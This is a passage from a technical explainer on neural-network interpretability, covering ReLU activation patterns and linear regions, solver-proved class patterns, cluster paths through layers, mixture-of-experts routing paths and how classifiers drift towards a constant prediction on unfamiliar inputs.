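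For example, we can feed the tiny network's original output into one more neuron, ReLU(5 − 2h₁ − h₂), and take that neuron's activation as the new output. For the input (0, 7), only h₂ is on, and for (1, −5), only h₁ is on. In both cases 2h₁ + h₂ exceeds 5, so the new neuron is off and the output is 0. The two inputs therefore belong to the same linear region, even though their patterns differ. Regions can also merge if the formulas on either side of a boundary happen to be the same. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, two patterns have different slopes as long as each has at least one active neuron in every layer. The number of patterns is therefore usually similar to the number of linear regions.

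Activation regions are always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs in a region stays inside it. Each first-layer neuron divides the input space along a flat boundary, and its state corresponds to one side. Once the first-layer states are fixed, every sum in the second layer is a linear function of the input, so each second-layer neuron's state also corresponds to one side of a flat boundary. The same holds for each later layer once the states before it are fixed. An activation region is the overlap of all these sides, and an overlap of convex sets is convex. Linear regions need not be convex. In the extended network, (0, 7) and (1, −5) lie in the same linear region, but their midpoint, (0.5, 1), lies outside it because the output there is 4.5 and not 0.

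### How many patterns are possible?

A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, but some may not occur for any input. On a plane, N straight lines in general position create 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. The tiny network's two lines create four regions, so all four patterns occur. With 60 neurons in one layer, the formula gives 1,831 regions, compared with 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) conceivable patterns.

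In deeper networks the boundaries bend wherever they cross the boundary of an earlier neuron, and specially constructed networks can have a number of regions that grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick show that the average network is far from this maximum. For a network with N neurons, n input numbers and random weights and biases, the average number of activation regions in a large enough cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most:

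(T × N)ⁿ / n! if N is at least n

2ᴺ if N is at most n

Depth does not appear in the bound, although the constant T may depend on it. The theorem requires that:

- the weights vary continuously, and so do the biases, even when all the other values are known;
- no neuron's sum is, on average, too sensitive to small changes in the input;
- the biases do not concentrate too tightly around particular values;
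- no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks.

Wide networks with standard random starting weights satisfy the condition on sensitivity, but they may not after training, for which the evidence is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. For three layers of 20 neurons, a simpler estimate, N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, gives 1,800 regions. The count started close to that and changed little over 20 passes through the training data. They also trained a network of 96 neurons to memorise random labels for random points on a plane, a task on which more regions should help. The estimate was 4,608, and training raised the count by no more than a small factor.

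### Why few regions on a plane does not mean few patterns among images

The bound does not establish that a trained network handles its images with only a few patterns, though this may be true. Yahiaoui and colleagues come close to inferring it when they cite the result as a reason why groups of similar inputs will not reach the largest possible number of regions. The input dimension is an exponent in the bound, and it rises from 2 for a plane to 784, the number of pixels, for an MNIST image.

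A network of 60 neurons has fewer neurons than an MNIST image has pixels, so the second case of the bound applies, which allows all 2⁶⁰ patterns and so rules none out. The bound also rules out nothing even with 1,024 neurons. With T set to 1, the first case gives about 10⁴³⁰ patterns, more than the 10³⁰⁸ that are possible with 1,024 neurons. The formula drops below 2ᴺ only when there are roughly three times as many neurons as inputs. If all 1,024 neurons were in one layer with random weights and biases, almost every possible pattern would occur for some input, though that input might not look like an image.

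The count of 1,800 is similarly limited because it covers one slice through two images, and nearly all other images lie elsewhere. A training set of 60,000 images can produce at most 60,000 patterns, and the theorem allows every image to have its own. Only a count on real images can show how many patterns they produce in a particular network. The same applies to monitors that store the patterns of familiar inputs and check new ones against them. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) attempts something close to such a count for a digit classifier with three layers of 16 neurons. It estimates each class's most probable patterns from the mean and covariance of the training images, then measures how many test images have a pattern on the list. The share rises as the list gets longer, so whether the patterns are "few" depends on how many images one is willing to miss.

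Other properties of a network can rule out patterns even when the input has many dimensions. In a network without biases, a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero is off for every input, which eliminates half of all conceivable patterns (*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, 2026). Narrow layers also restrict what later layers can do. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) studied MNIST networks with 22 neurons split between two hidden layers. They improved an older upper bound on the number of regions by working out which neurons can switch. This closed 98% of the gap between the older bound and the true count with 21 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, but none of the gap with 11 in each.

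### Proving that a pattern implies a label

A full pattern may fit only a handful of images, so it describes a class poorly. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) instead uses partial patterns, which specify the states of some neurons and leave the others free. The paper calls these neural activation patterns. Bäuerle and colleagues use the same name for something unrelated, their groups of similar inputs.

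Finding a pattern for the digit 0 starts with running the training images of 0 through the network. A neuron must be on in the pattern if at least a share δ of the images activate it, and off if at least a share δ leave it inactive. All other neurons can be on or off. The table shows how many MNIST test images match the resulting patterns.

| δ | Images of 0 that match (of 980) | Images of other digits that match |
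|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 |

Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter because more neurons qualify for it. At δ = 0.99, each specified neuron is in the required state for at least 99% of the training images of 0, but an image must match all the specified neurons at once, and only 79% of the test images do.

The zeros in the last column show that no such image turned up in the test set, not that none exists. To rule one out, Geng and colleagues use Marabou, a program that searches for a counterexample: an input that matches the pattern but for which another class scores at least as high. Take the tiny network with the two scores s₁ and s₂, and the claim that class 1 wins whenever both neurons are on. A counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

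x₁ − x₂ > 0

x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0

s₂ ≥ s₁

Since s₁ − s₂ = 3h₁, the third condition requires h₁ to be zero or less, which contradicts the first. This proves the claim for all the infinitely many inputs with this pattern.

Fixing a neuron as on or off makes the search easier because it replaces the neuron's ReLU with a linear condition. Each neuron that isn't fixed can be either on or off, so k such neurons leave up to 2ᵏ cases to consider. The general problem is NP-complete, as *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) notes, and is hard to solve for large networks.

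Proofs based on activation patterns cover more images than older methods, which typically prove that a label stays the same when each pixel of a known image changes by no more than a small amount. On MNIST, such neighbourhoods around the training images contained none of the test images, whereas Geng and colleagues report provable patterns that cover up to 84% of them. These proofs guarantee the network's answer, but not that the answer is correct. For example, one test image labelled 7 matches the proven pattern for the digit 1, so the network is guaranteed to answer 1.

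Proofs also vary in how much they cover, so a report that a rule is "proved" means little without the size of the region covered. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that finds on/off rules for a single layer using a decision tree, which splits the data by one neuron at a time. One rule specified the states of 15 neurons in a digit classifier. The network correctly labelled all 917 matching training images as 2, but only 94.7% of the matching images in a separate set, which illustrates why a rule that fits the training data perfectly still needs a proof. The tool first tries to prove a rule for all inputs within the range of values that the matching training images span. If this fails, it restricts the layer's activations to those of one matching image, and then restricts the input to that image as well. The last step always succeeds because it only confirms the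 network's already known answer for that image.

### Minimal patterns and "essential" neurons

Many neurons in a class pattern may be unnecessary for the proof. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove these neurons from the pattern one at a time. They start from a class pattern that the solver can prove, free one neuron, and run the solver again. They leave the neuron free if the proof still succeeds, restore it if not, and move on to the next.

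In the tiny network, the proof still holds after freeing h₂, because h₂ adds equally to both scores. Freeing h₁ as well allows the input (1, 4), for which both scores are 4, so class 1 no longer always has the higher score. The resulting pattern is "h₁ on". It is minimal in the sense that freeing anything further breaks the proof, but it isn't necessarily the smallest possible pattern. Going through the neurons in a different order can lead to a different one.

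This procedure needs about one solver run per neuron. A faster version frees random groups of neurons at once. The table compares both with the original class pattern for a breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and an MNIST classifier with four layers of 256.

| Network and class | Method | Neurons specified | Solver runs | Test inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | Class pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.4% |
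| | One neuron at a time | 31 | 102 | 95.4% |
| | Random groups | 42 | 47 | 92.3% |
| MNIST, digit 0 | Class pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| | One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| | Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |

Coverage rises because an input has fewer conditions to meet. But 480 neurons are still nearly half of the MNIST network, too many for a person to read as an explanation. Some may remain only because Geng and colleagues kept a neuron whenever a solver run exceeded five minutes. They also count a pattern as proven even if the guarantee holds only for matching inputs close to a reference image, so the coverage figures do not by themselves show that every matching input will receive the label.

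Geng and colleagues call a neuron essential if it belongs to at least one minimal pattern, and they describe the link between such neurons and the network's answers as causal. Their formal definition is weaker than the usual meaning of "essential", because another minimal pattern may omit the neuron. For example, a copy of h₁ with outgoing weights of zero would count as essential, because "copy on" is also a minimal pattern that proves class 1, but the copy, like h₃ in the earlier example, has no effect on the output. The solver proves that a neuron's state implies the label for every input in question, which is much stronger than a correlation in test data, but it does not prove that the neuron produces the label.

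For larger networks, Geng and colleagues estimate the essential neurons without a solver. They alter images slightly until the network misclassifies them, then collect the neurons whose states no longer match the class pattern. They applied this method to the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of the image classifier VGG-19, which is too large for the solver. None of the altered images they tested matched the estimated pattern for its original class. This is encouraging, but the alterations were designed only to change the label, so an attack that also tries to preserve the pattern might succeed.

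### What a shared pattern leaves open

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes inputs with identical patterns as "processed identically by the network". Such inputs do share a formula, but the neurons and parts of the input that contribute most to the answer can differ. In the tiny network, (3, 0) and (4, 3) both have the pattern (1, 1), the formula 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 and the output 8. Their activations are (3, 2) and (1, 6), and h₁ supplies 6 of the 8 for the first input but only 2 for the second. An image classifier could likewise apply one formula to two photographs of dogs, with most of the score coming from the dog in one and from the grass in the other. A partial pattern determines even less, because it covers many activation regions with different formulas.

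An on/off pattern determines the exact calculation only if it includes the state of every neuron. Convolutional networks with ReLU still have one linear formula per pattern, as Yahiaoui and colleagues explain, but the pattern must include each channel's state at every position in the image, rather than one state per channel. If the network also uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, we also need to know which position supplied that value.

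In most transformers, the on/off pattern does not fix the calculation, for three reasons. First, their neurons often use smooth functions instead of ReLU, such as GELU, which multiplies a neuron's sum by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. GELU's slope is about 0.58 at a sum of 0.1 and 1.09 at a sum of 2, so we cannot tell which slope applies just from knowing that the neuron is "on". Negative sums also affect the output, since GELU turns −0.5 into about −0.15 rather than zero.

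Second, attention weights and the information they multiply both depend on the input, and a product of two changing quantities is not a linear function. Third, normalisation layers divide each hidden state by a measure of its size. Doubling a hidden state therefore leaves the result almost unchanged, whereas a linear formula without a constant term would double it. We can still get a linear formula for one input by fixing the attention weights, the divisors and each neuron's ratio of activation to sum at their values for that input. But another input with the same on/off bits will generally have different values, and so a different formula.

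## Joining the layers into a path

The full on/off pattern of a ReLU network determines the formula the network applies to an input, but with thousands of neurons the pattern is too long to read. A path, such as 2→5→1, is a far shorter signature. It has one entry per layer, usually the number of the group that the input's activation vector belongs to. Bäuerle and colleagues traced an informal path of this kind when they followed a moving van from group to group through ResNet-50. Paths are short enough to count and compare, but two inputs with the same path may have less in common than the shared path suggests.

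### Neighbours in every layer

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) found, for each layer, the 75 training images whose activation vectors had the highest cosine similarity to a new image's vector, and noted their labels. For each class, they counted how many of these neighbours, across all layers, had a different label. They predicted the class with the lowest count.

To judge whether a new image has unusually many disagreeing neighbours, they counted the neighbours that disagreed with the correct label for each of several hundred held-out images. The new image's credibility is the share of held-out images with a count at least as high. Suppose four layers supply 300 neighbours for the new image, and 40 of them disagree with the answer "dog". If 60 of 750 held-out images have 40 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 60/750, or 8%.

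Predicting in this way was almost as accurate on MNIST as the network itself (99.1% against 99.2%). When the MNIST network received images of letters, its highest softmax probability averaged 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. When a network that reads house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages were 52% and 15%. These gaps partly reflect a difference in scale, because softmax also gave most familiar images more than 80%, while their credibility was spread over the whole range. The AUROC would give a fairer comparison.

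The neighbours can also be used to explain a prediction. A ResNet classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". In the last hidden layer, the ten nearest training images showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players on green backgrounds. They conjecture that the ball contributed to the first prediction. The neighbours are weak evidence for this, because the search covered only images of the predicted class and the players also resembled Obama in skin colour, pose and clothing. The crop is better evidence, because changing the input changed the prediction.

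### From neighbours to clusters

A list of 75 neighbours per layer is still long to read. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) replaced it with a single cluster number per layer. They sorted the activation vectors of an MNIST network's second convolutional layer into 30 clusters and those of the next layer into 15. They then drew a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band shows how many images go from a cluster in one layer to a cluster in the next.

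Four paths covered 97.3% of the images of the digit 0. They started in different clusters, which corresponded to four ways of writing a 0, and all led to the same cluster in the next layer. Thin bands showed unusual cases, such as a few images that the network labelled 0 although nearly everything else in their cluster was a 6.

The same method works over time. İrsoy and Alpaydın applied it to a recurrent network that updates one set of activations as it receives each new pen position. While the pen drew the top curve that 2, 3 and 7 have in common, all three digits were in one cluster. The 7s separated from that cluster once the stroke had gone far enough down to rule out 2 and 3.

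### Building a cluster path

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, built on PathFinder and added ways to measure how good the paths are. Their procedure leaves the trained network unchanged:

1. Run a set of training images through the network and record the activation vectors in the chosen layers.
2. Cluster each layer's vectors separately with k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
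3. Run a new input through the network and find the nearest centre in each layer by Euclidean distance.
4. Write down the numbers of these centres in order.

Suppose the tiny network's hidden layer has two centres, (1, 2) for cluster 0 and (0, 5) for cluster 1, and its output has centres 4 for cluster 0 and 10 for cluster 1.

| Input | Hidden activations | Distance to (1, 2) | Distance to (0, 5) | Output | Path |
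|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0 | 3.16 | 4 | 0→0 |
| (1, 4) | (0, 4) | 2.24 | 1 | 4 | 1→0 |
| (4, 1) | (3, 4) | 2.83 | 3.16 | 10 | 0→1 |

The paths show that (2, 1) and (1, 4) reached the same output from different hidden activations. But a path can also change when the calculation stays the same. The activations for (4, 1) are almost equally far from both hidden centres. Raising the second input from 1 to 1.3 changes them to (2.7, 4.3), which is closer to (0, 5), so the path becomes 1→1. Both neurons are still on, the network still applies the same formula, and the output only falls from 10 to 9.7.

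Kroeger and Bindschaedler define four measures. Path complexity is the number of possible paths, which is the product of the cluster counts in all layers:

Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L

Path agreement compares an input's path with the path of an altered copy, such as the same image with added noise. It is the share of layers at which the two paths match (one minus the Hamming distance per layer), averaged over all inputs. Weighted purity is the share of inputs whose true class is the most common one on their path. It rises automatically as paths contain fewer inputs, and is 100% if every path contains only one.

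Decision-alignment faithfulness is the share of inputs for which a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, correctly predicts the network's answer from the path alone. The forest is trained on 80% of the paths and tested on the rest. Despite its name, the metric measures only how well the path predicts the answer, not whether the network uses the differences between clusters.

### A planted shortcut

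To test whether paths reveal what a network has learned, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small convolutional network on photographs of cats and dogs, each with a coloured square patch added at a random position. In 90% of the images, cats had a red patch and dogs a blue one. The network's accuracy was 96.5% on test images with the same arrangement and 54% when the patch colours were random. A rule that used only the patch would score about 95% on the original arrangement, because it would correctly classify all of the 90% with the usual colour and half of the rest. The network had therefore learned very little about the animals.

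They clustered four layers, with two clusters in each of the three hidden layers and three for the class scores. Of 10,000 images, all but three followed one of these paths:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The most informative images are those in which colour and species suggest different answers. The blue-patch path contains 52 cats but only two red patches, so at least 50 of those cats had a blue patch and were grouped with the dogs. By the same reasoning, at least 36 dogs with a red patch were grouped with the cats. The paths therefore follow colour rather than species. The stronger evidence that the network's answers depend on colour is that accuracy fell when the researchers changed the colours but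 kept the animals the same.

Weighted purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when the colours were random, which Kroeger and Bindschaedler take as confirmation. The drop adds little evidence, because purity is nearly the same as accuracy in both cases. Each path includes a cluster of class scores, so the network gives most of the images on a path the same answer. The share of those images with the most common true label must therefore be close to the share the network gets right.

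Reducing each hidden layer to two clusters also hides part of the shortcut. Images with a red patch and images with patches of assorted colours have the same first three entries, 1→0→0, and separate only at the class scores. Judging by the hidden layers' clusters alone, the network appears to detect blue but not red. The activations themselves do distinguish red. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied Papernot and McDaniel's method to images with random patch colours, more than 90% of the neighbours of red-patch images in every layer also had red patches.

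The advantage of clusters is that they need less storage. The cluster centres for a path through a few moderately sized layers take up less than 10 megabytes, while the neighbour method has to keep every training image's activations, which can take up many gigabytes.

### Predicting the answer from the path

The second experiment used a network that classifies celebrities in photographs as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used five clusters for each of three hidden layers and for the class scores, then varied the number for the class scores.

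| Layers in the path | Clusters for the class scores | Answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores only | 5 | 71% |
| Three hidden layers only | None | 78% |
| All four | 5 | 81% |
| All four | 10 | 88% |
| All four | 15 | About 90% |

The rise from 71% to 81% shows that the hidden layers' clusters contain information that the five final clusters lack. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, so the exact class scores predict it perfectly. Adding final clusters describes that answer more precisely, but the resulting improvement from 81% to 90% is not further evidence of how the network reached it. The 78% from the hidden layers is more relevant, though it is not directly comparable with the 71%, because three layers of five clusters allow 125 combinations, compared with five for the final layer alone.

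The images on each path suggested what the clusters might represent. Two paths for grey hair differed only in the first clustered layer. One contained men and women in photographs with yellow and pink tints, and the other contained men with dark-grey hair in formal suits. A path for blond hair had warm, earth-coloured backgrounds and included several people with brown hair whom the network had labelled blond. Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that clothing and hair shade "very likely guided" the answers on the path with the suits. The images don't support that conclusion, for the same reason as with the tench and the anglers, because grey-haired men in celebrity photographs may simply often wear suits. Replacing the suit with a T-shirt and seeing whether the answer changes would test whether the suit matters.

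### Paths change before predictions do

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also altered 1,000 of the celebrity photographs. With random noise of standard deviation 0.1, path agreement stayed at 97% or more and accuracy at 99% or more. At 0.25, agreement was 90% and accuracy 93%. From 0.5 upwards, agreement was below 40% and accuracy fell to 73%. Accuracy seems to mean agreement with the network's answer for the unaltered photograph, since it starts at 100% although the network labels only about 87% of test images correctly.

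Rotating the image by up to 10 degrees left 91.6% of cluster assignments and 96.3% of answers unchanged. Shifting it by up to 5% of its width and height left 80.6% of assignments and 91.1% of answers unchanged. Kroeger and Bindschaedler write that agreement fell to 78% with a 10-degree rotation and scaling, but their table gives 87.2% for that combination and 78.0% for shifting and scaling without rotation. One likely reason shifts have a larger effect is that the first clustered vector lists each channel's values at all 64 positions, so moving a face moves its values to different entries.

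They recommend path agreement as an early warning that a network is becoming unreliable. The figures fit this, but the two measures count different things. Path agreement counts layers, so an image with one changed layer out of four still scores 75%. An average of 90% therefore means between 10% and 40% of images changed path. Some of those images may have crossed a boundary between two centres, like the input (4, 1.3), with no important change in the calculation.

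### Most paths are rare

For a larger test, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used a vision transformer that classifies photographs into 1,000 classes. They grouped the hidden states after each of three of its 12 blocks into 20 clusters, and the class scores into 100 clusters. This allows 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000 paths. K-means suits hidden states because it uses Euclidean distance, which does not depend on the direction of the axes.

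Only 28,712 paths occurred, or 3.6% of those possible. The 100 most frequent covered 17% of the images, and the top 1,000 covered 47%. The 3.6% exaggerates the concentration, because the test's 150,000 images could have produced at most 150,000 paths. But the images still share paths far more than chance would predict, since assigning them to paths at random would have produced about 137,000 paths, nearly five times as many as occurred.

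The other 53% of images, about 79,500, were spread over the remaining 27,712 paths, fewer than three images per path on average. Many familiar images therefore follow rare paths, so a rare path alone is poor evidence that an image is unusual. This matters for Kroeger and Bindschaedler's use of rare paths to flag unfamiliar inputs. How many images follow rare paths also depends on the number of clusters. The hair-colour network used 131 of only 625 possible paths, and the 40 most frequent covered about 93% of the images.

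### Choosing layers and clusters

There is no established way to choose the layers. Kroeger and Bindschaedler write that their choice of layers for flagging unfamiliar inputs was "guided by intuition". Like İrsoy and Alpaydın, they leave out early convolutional layers, which they treat as mere feature extractors. Leaving them out could hide a shortcut based on colour or texture if later layers keep only its effect on the answer. In the transformer, they use every fourth block to limit the number of paths, so the path includes nothing between the ninth block and the class scores.

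The two teams give different advice on how many clusters to use. İrsoy and Alpaydın prefer too many to too few, because a cluster that mixes different activations is harder to interpret than a group split in two. Kroeger and Bindschaedler choose the smallest number at which faithfulness stops rising. Their rule keeps paths readable. But it selects clusters by how well they predict the answer, so it may merge inputs that a path should distinguish because they reach the same answer in different ways.

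Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) note in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* that k-means handles large datasets but may find less coherent concepts than hierarchical clustering, whose memory needs grow with the square of the number of inputs. K-means also puts every input in a cluster, whether or not the data has distinct groups. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a method that can leave points ungrouped was used to cluster sentence vectors from a language model's reasoning, and it classed 77.1% of them as noise. K-means assigned all of them to 12 clusters, but the clusters matched labels of the sentences' meaning poorly, scoring 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the paper refers to them only by number.

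### Does a shared path mean a shared concept?

Kroeger and Bindschaedler's central hypothesis is that if two inputs follow the same path, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts. The planted shortcut is evidence against a strict version of this hypothesis, since red patches and patches of assorted colours shared three clusters in a row.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler named the transformer's concepts by grouping paths that differ in exactly one layer and showing images from each to GPT-4o-mini, a language model. The prompt asked for the visual motif that best distinguished each cluster. In the first block the labels included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones", and in the fifth "clear-sky backdrop" and "cloudy backgrounds". Others were vague, such as "forms", "shapes" and "light". Kroeger and Bindschaedler judge that the labels agree with what people see in the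 images. But a language model asked for a distinguishing motif will usually give one, even if the cluster has no single theme. A stricter test would be whether someone given only the labels can assign new images to the right clusters, though even success would not show that the network uses the features the labels describe.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that paths offer "layer-wise statistical correlation as opposed to causal, neuron-specific guarantees". They also write that paths let practitioners "pinpoint precise visual attributes driving each decision", but that would require causal evidence.

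One way to get such evidence is to replace the network's activations with their cluster centres and check whether its answers change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head attends to, using small transformers that completed strings of nested brackets. With centres computed from training strings, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures, but their predictions diverged on new structures, which the original handled almost perfectly. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones that the network needed for new strings. Clusters that summarise a network well on familiar inputs may therefore misrepresent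 how it works on new ones.

### Networks with built-in paths

Some language models have paths built into their design. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. A token's expert path is the sequence of experts with the highest router scores. Researchers don't have to choose clusters to define this path, and different experts perform different calculations.

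Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found that single experts handle unrelated tokens, while tokens that take the same path through several layers tend to have related meanings, even across languages. For example, a colon takes different paths in a clock time, before a list, and before a variable's type in Python code.

They also built cluster paths in GPT-OSS-20B by running k-means on nine middle layers and grouping tokens that shared the same clusters in all nine. When they used full hidden states, most groups were repeats of one token, with an average of 1.4 different tokens in a sample of ten. When they used only the part of the hidden state that the router can read, the average rose to 4.3, and the tokens were related by function. An automated check rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable in both cases. The same tokens and layers therefore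 gave two interpretable sets of paths, one organised mainly by the token's identity and the other by its role.

Counting paths is as hard here as in the vision transformer. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that tokens concentrate in a small fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ paths through a model with 24 layers of 16 experts, but a sample of seven million tokens could not cover more than a small fraction. The entropy of the paths, which measures how evenly the tokens are spread over them, is a better guide. It was 22.2 bits for a standard model, close to the 22.7 bits it would have been if every token had taken a different path. Some paths did specialise, for instance in punctuation, people's names or verbs such as "said".

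Because the router selects the experts, researchers can also force a token onto a path and observe the effect. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) raised the router's scores for chosen experts in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they sent the colon of a type annotation along the path for clock times, the model wrote digits instead of Python types. Digits made up 79% of the text, compared with 9% without the intervention and 2% with a random path, which shows that the path affects this choice of format.

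Paths for topics had a weaker effect. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but this raised their probability only to 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of nine topics, religion and money had strong effects, law had a weak one, and the other six had no reliable effect. The intervention partly exaggerated these effects, because it gave the chosen expert a weight of about 0.96, while a top-ranked expert normally has about 0.42. At roughly the normal weight, the religion path still more than tripled the probability of religious words. The path for nature, however, made religious words more likely and words about nature less likely. Athmaram and colleagues had built it from the experts the model uses most often for words about nature, so a path that reliably accompanies a concept does not necessarily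 steer the model towards it.

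## How image classifiers respond to unfamiliar inputs

In the vision transformer, more than half of the familiar images followed rare paths, so a rare path does not show that an unfamiliar image takes a different route through the network. A photograph of a bicycle might activate different neurons from those that respond to cats and dogs, or activate the same neurons more weakly. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because a weak response in one layer can result from an unusual combination of activations in the previous layer.

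### What each answer predicts

Suppose a penultimate layer has three neurons, and their average activations for photographs of dogs are (4, 3, 0). The table compares this average with three possible responses to an unfamiliar photograph.

| Response | Activations | Length | Cosine similarity to the dog average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dog | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Usual neurons at half strength | (2, 1.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1 |
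| One usual neuron silent | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 0.60 |
| Another neuron active instead | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0.36 |

If unfamiliar images only activate the usual neurons more weakly, their activation vectors should be shorter but point in the usual direction. If they activate different neurons, the direction should change, while the length may stay the same. However, the vector also changes direction and gets shorter when one of the usual neurons is inactive, even though no new neurons are active. Low cosine similarity therefore does not by itself show that the network detected something new in the image.

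Weakening an input can also change which neurons respond. In the tiny network from the first section, the input (2, 1) produces the activations (1, 2). Halving the input changes the activations to (0.5, 0.5), so both neurons still respond. Reducing it to (0.6, 0.3) changes them to (0.3, 0), so h₂ no longer responds, because its bias of −1 doesn't shrink with the input.

### The drift towards a constant prediction

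Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often approach a fixed value as its inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the best constant prediction, meaning the one with the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

best constant = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

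Here the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data, and the loss L measures how wrong a prediction is. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant is the frequency of each class. If 70% of the training images show dogs and 30% show cats, the best constant is a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". For a network that predicts a number with a squared-error loss, it is the average of the training answers.

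Kang and colleagues tested this on seven image datasets and one text dataset.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same classes with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches |
| Product pictures of household and office objects | Photographs, clip art and artworks |
| 17 classes of living things | Other subclasses of the same classes |
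| 26 classes of non-living things | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries |
| Faces labelled by age | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

A simple classifier, trained to tell each test set apart from the training data, measured how unfamiliar that test set was. Its average confidence was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if they were perfectly distinct. The more distinct the test set, the closer the network's outputs usually were to the best constant prediction. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three different losses.

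As the images became noisier, the networks' outputs approached the best constant rather than zero. Shrinking all outputs towards zero would also make a classifier's probabilities more even, but some of the networks predicted both a value and its uncertainty, and their predicted uncertainty rose with the noise.

In all of these tests, the correct answer belonged to a class or range that the network had learned, unlike in the bicycle example. The result for the Amazon reviews is also less convincing than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, and networks are often less confident on such examples anyway.

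### How the signal fades from layer to layer

Kang and colleagues explain the drift as follows:

1. Training makes each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, and the activation vectors of familiar inputs lie largely along them.
2. The vectors of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the next layer's weighted sums are smaller.
3. The loss accumulates through the later layers.
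4. The biases do not depend on the input, so they supply a growing share of each sum.
5. The output approaches what the biases would produce on their own, which is close to the best constant.

The three-neuron layer illustrates the second step. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has incoming weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a bias of 0.5. Before the bias is added, the weighted sum is 5 for the average dog, (4, 3, 0), but only 1.8 for (0, 3, 4), although both vectors have a length of 5. If three successive layers each passed on only 36% of the usual signal, about 5% would remain, and the bias would matter more than the image. The weak response in the last layer would then result from unusual directions in earlier layers.

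Measurements on a four-layer MNIST network and a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 support this account. For several layers, Kang and colleagues divided the average squared length of the weighted sums for altered images by the average for familiar ones. In the later layers, this ratio fell steadily as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. In one layer of each network, they also measured how much of the activation vector lay along the directions to which the next weights respond most strongly, and found that this share fell too. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

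To test the last step, they calculated what each network would output if the signal entering one of its final layers were zero. The result closely matched the best constant. The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker, because it shows only that poor alignment, short vectors and constant predictions occur together. A more direct test would be to stretch an unfamiliar image's activations back to their usual length and check whether the output moves away from the constant.

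The mathematical theory covers a much simpler case, a two-class ReLU network without biases, trained with an exponential loss in infinitely small steps. If a smaller network can fit the data, a sufficiently deep and wide one ends up with weight matrices close to rank one, so each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction. If unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along that direction in at least one layer, the output is close to zero. Kang and colleagues suppose that this is usually the case, because training never adjusts the weights to fit unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem does not prove it.

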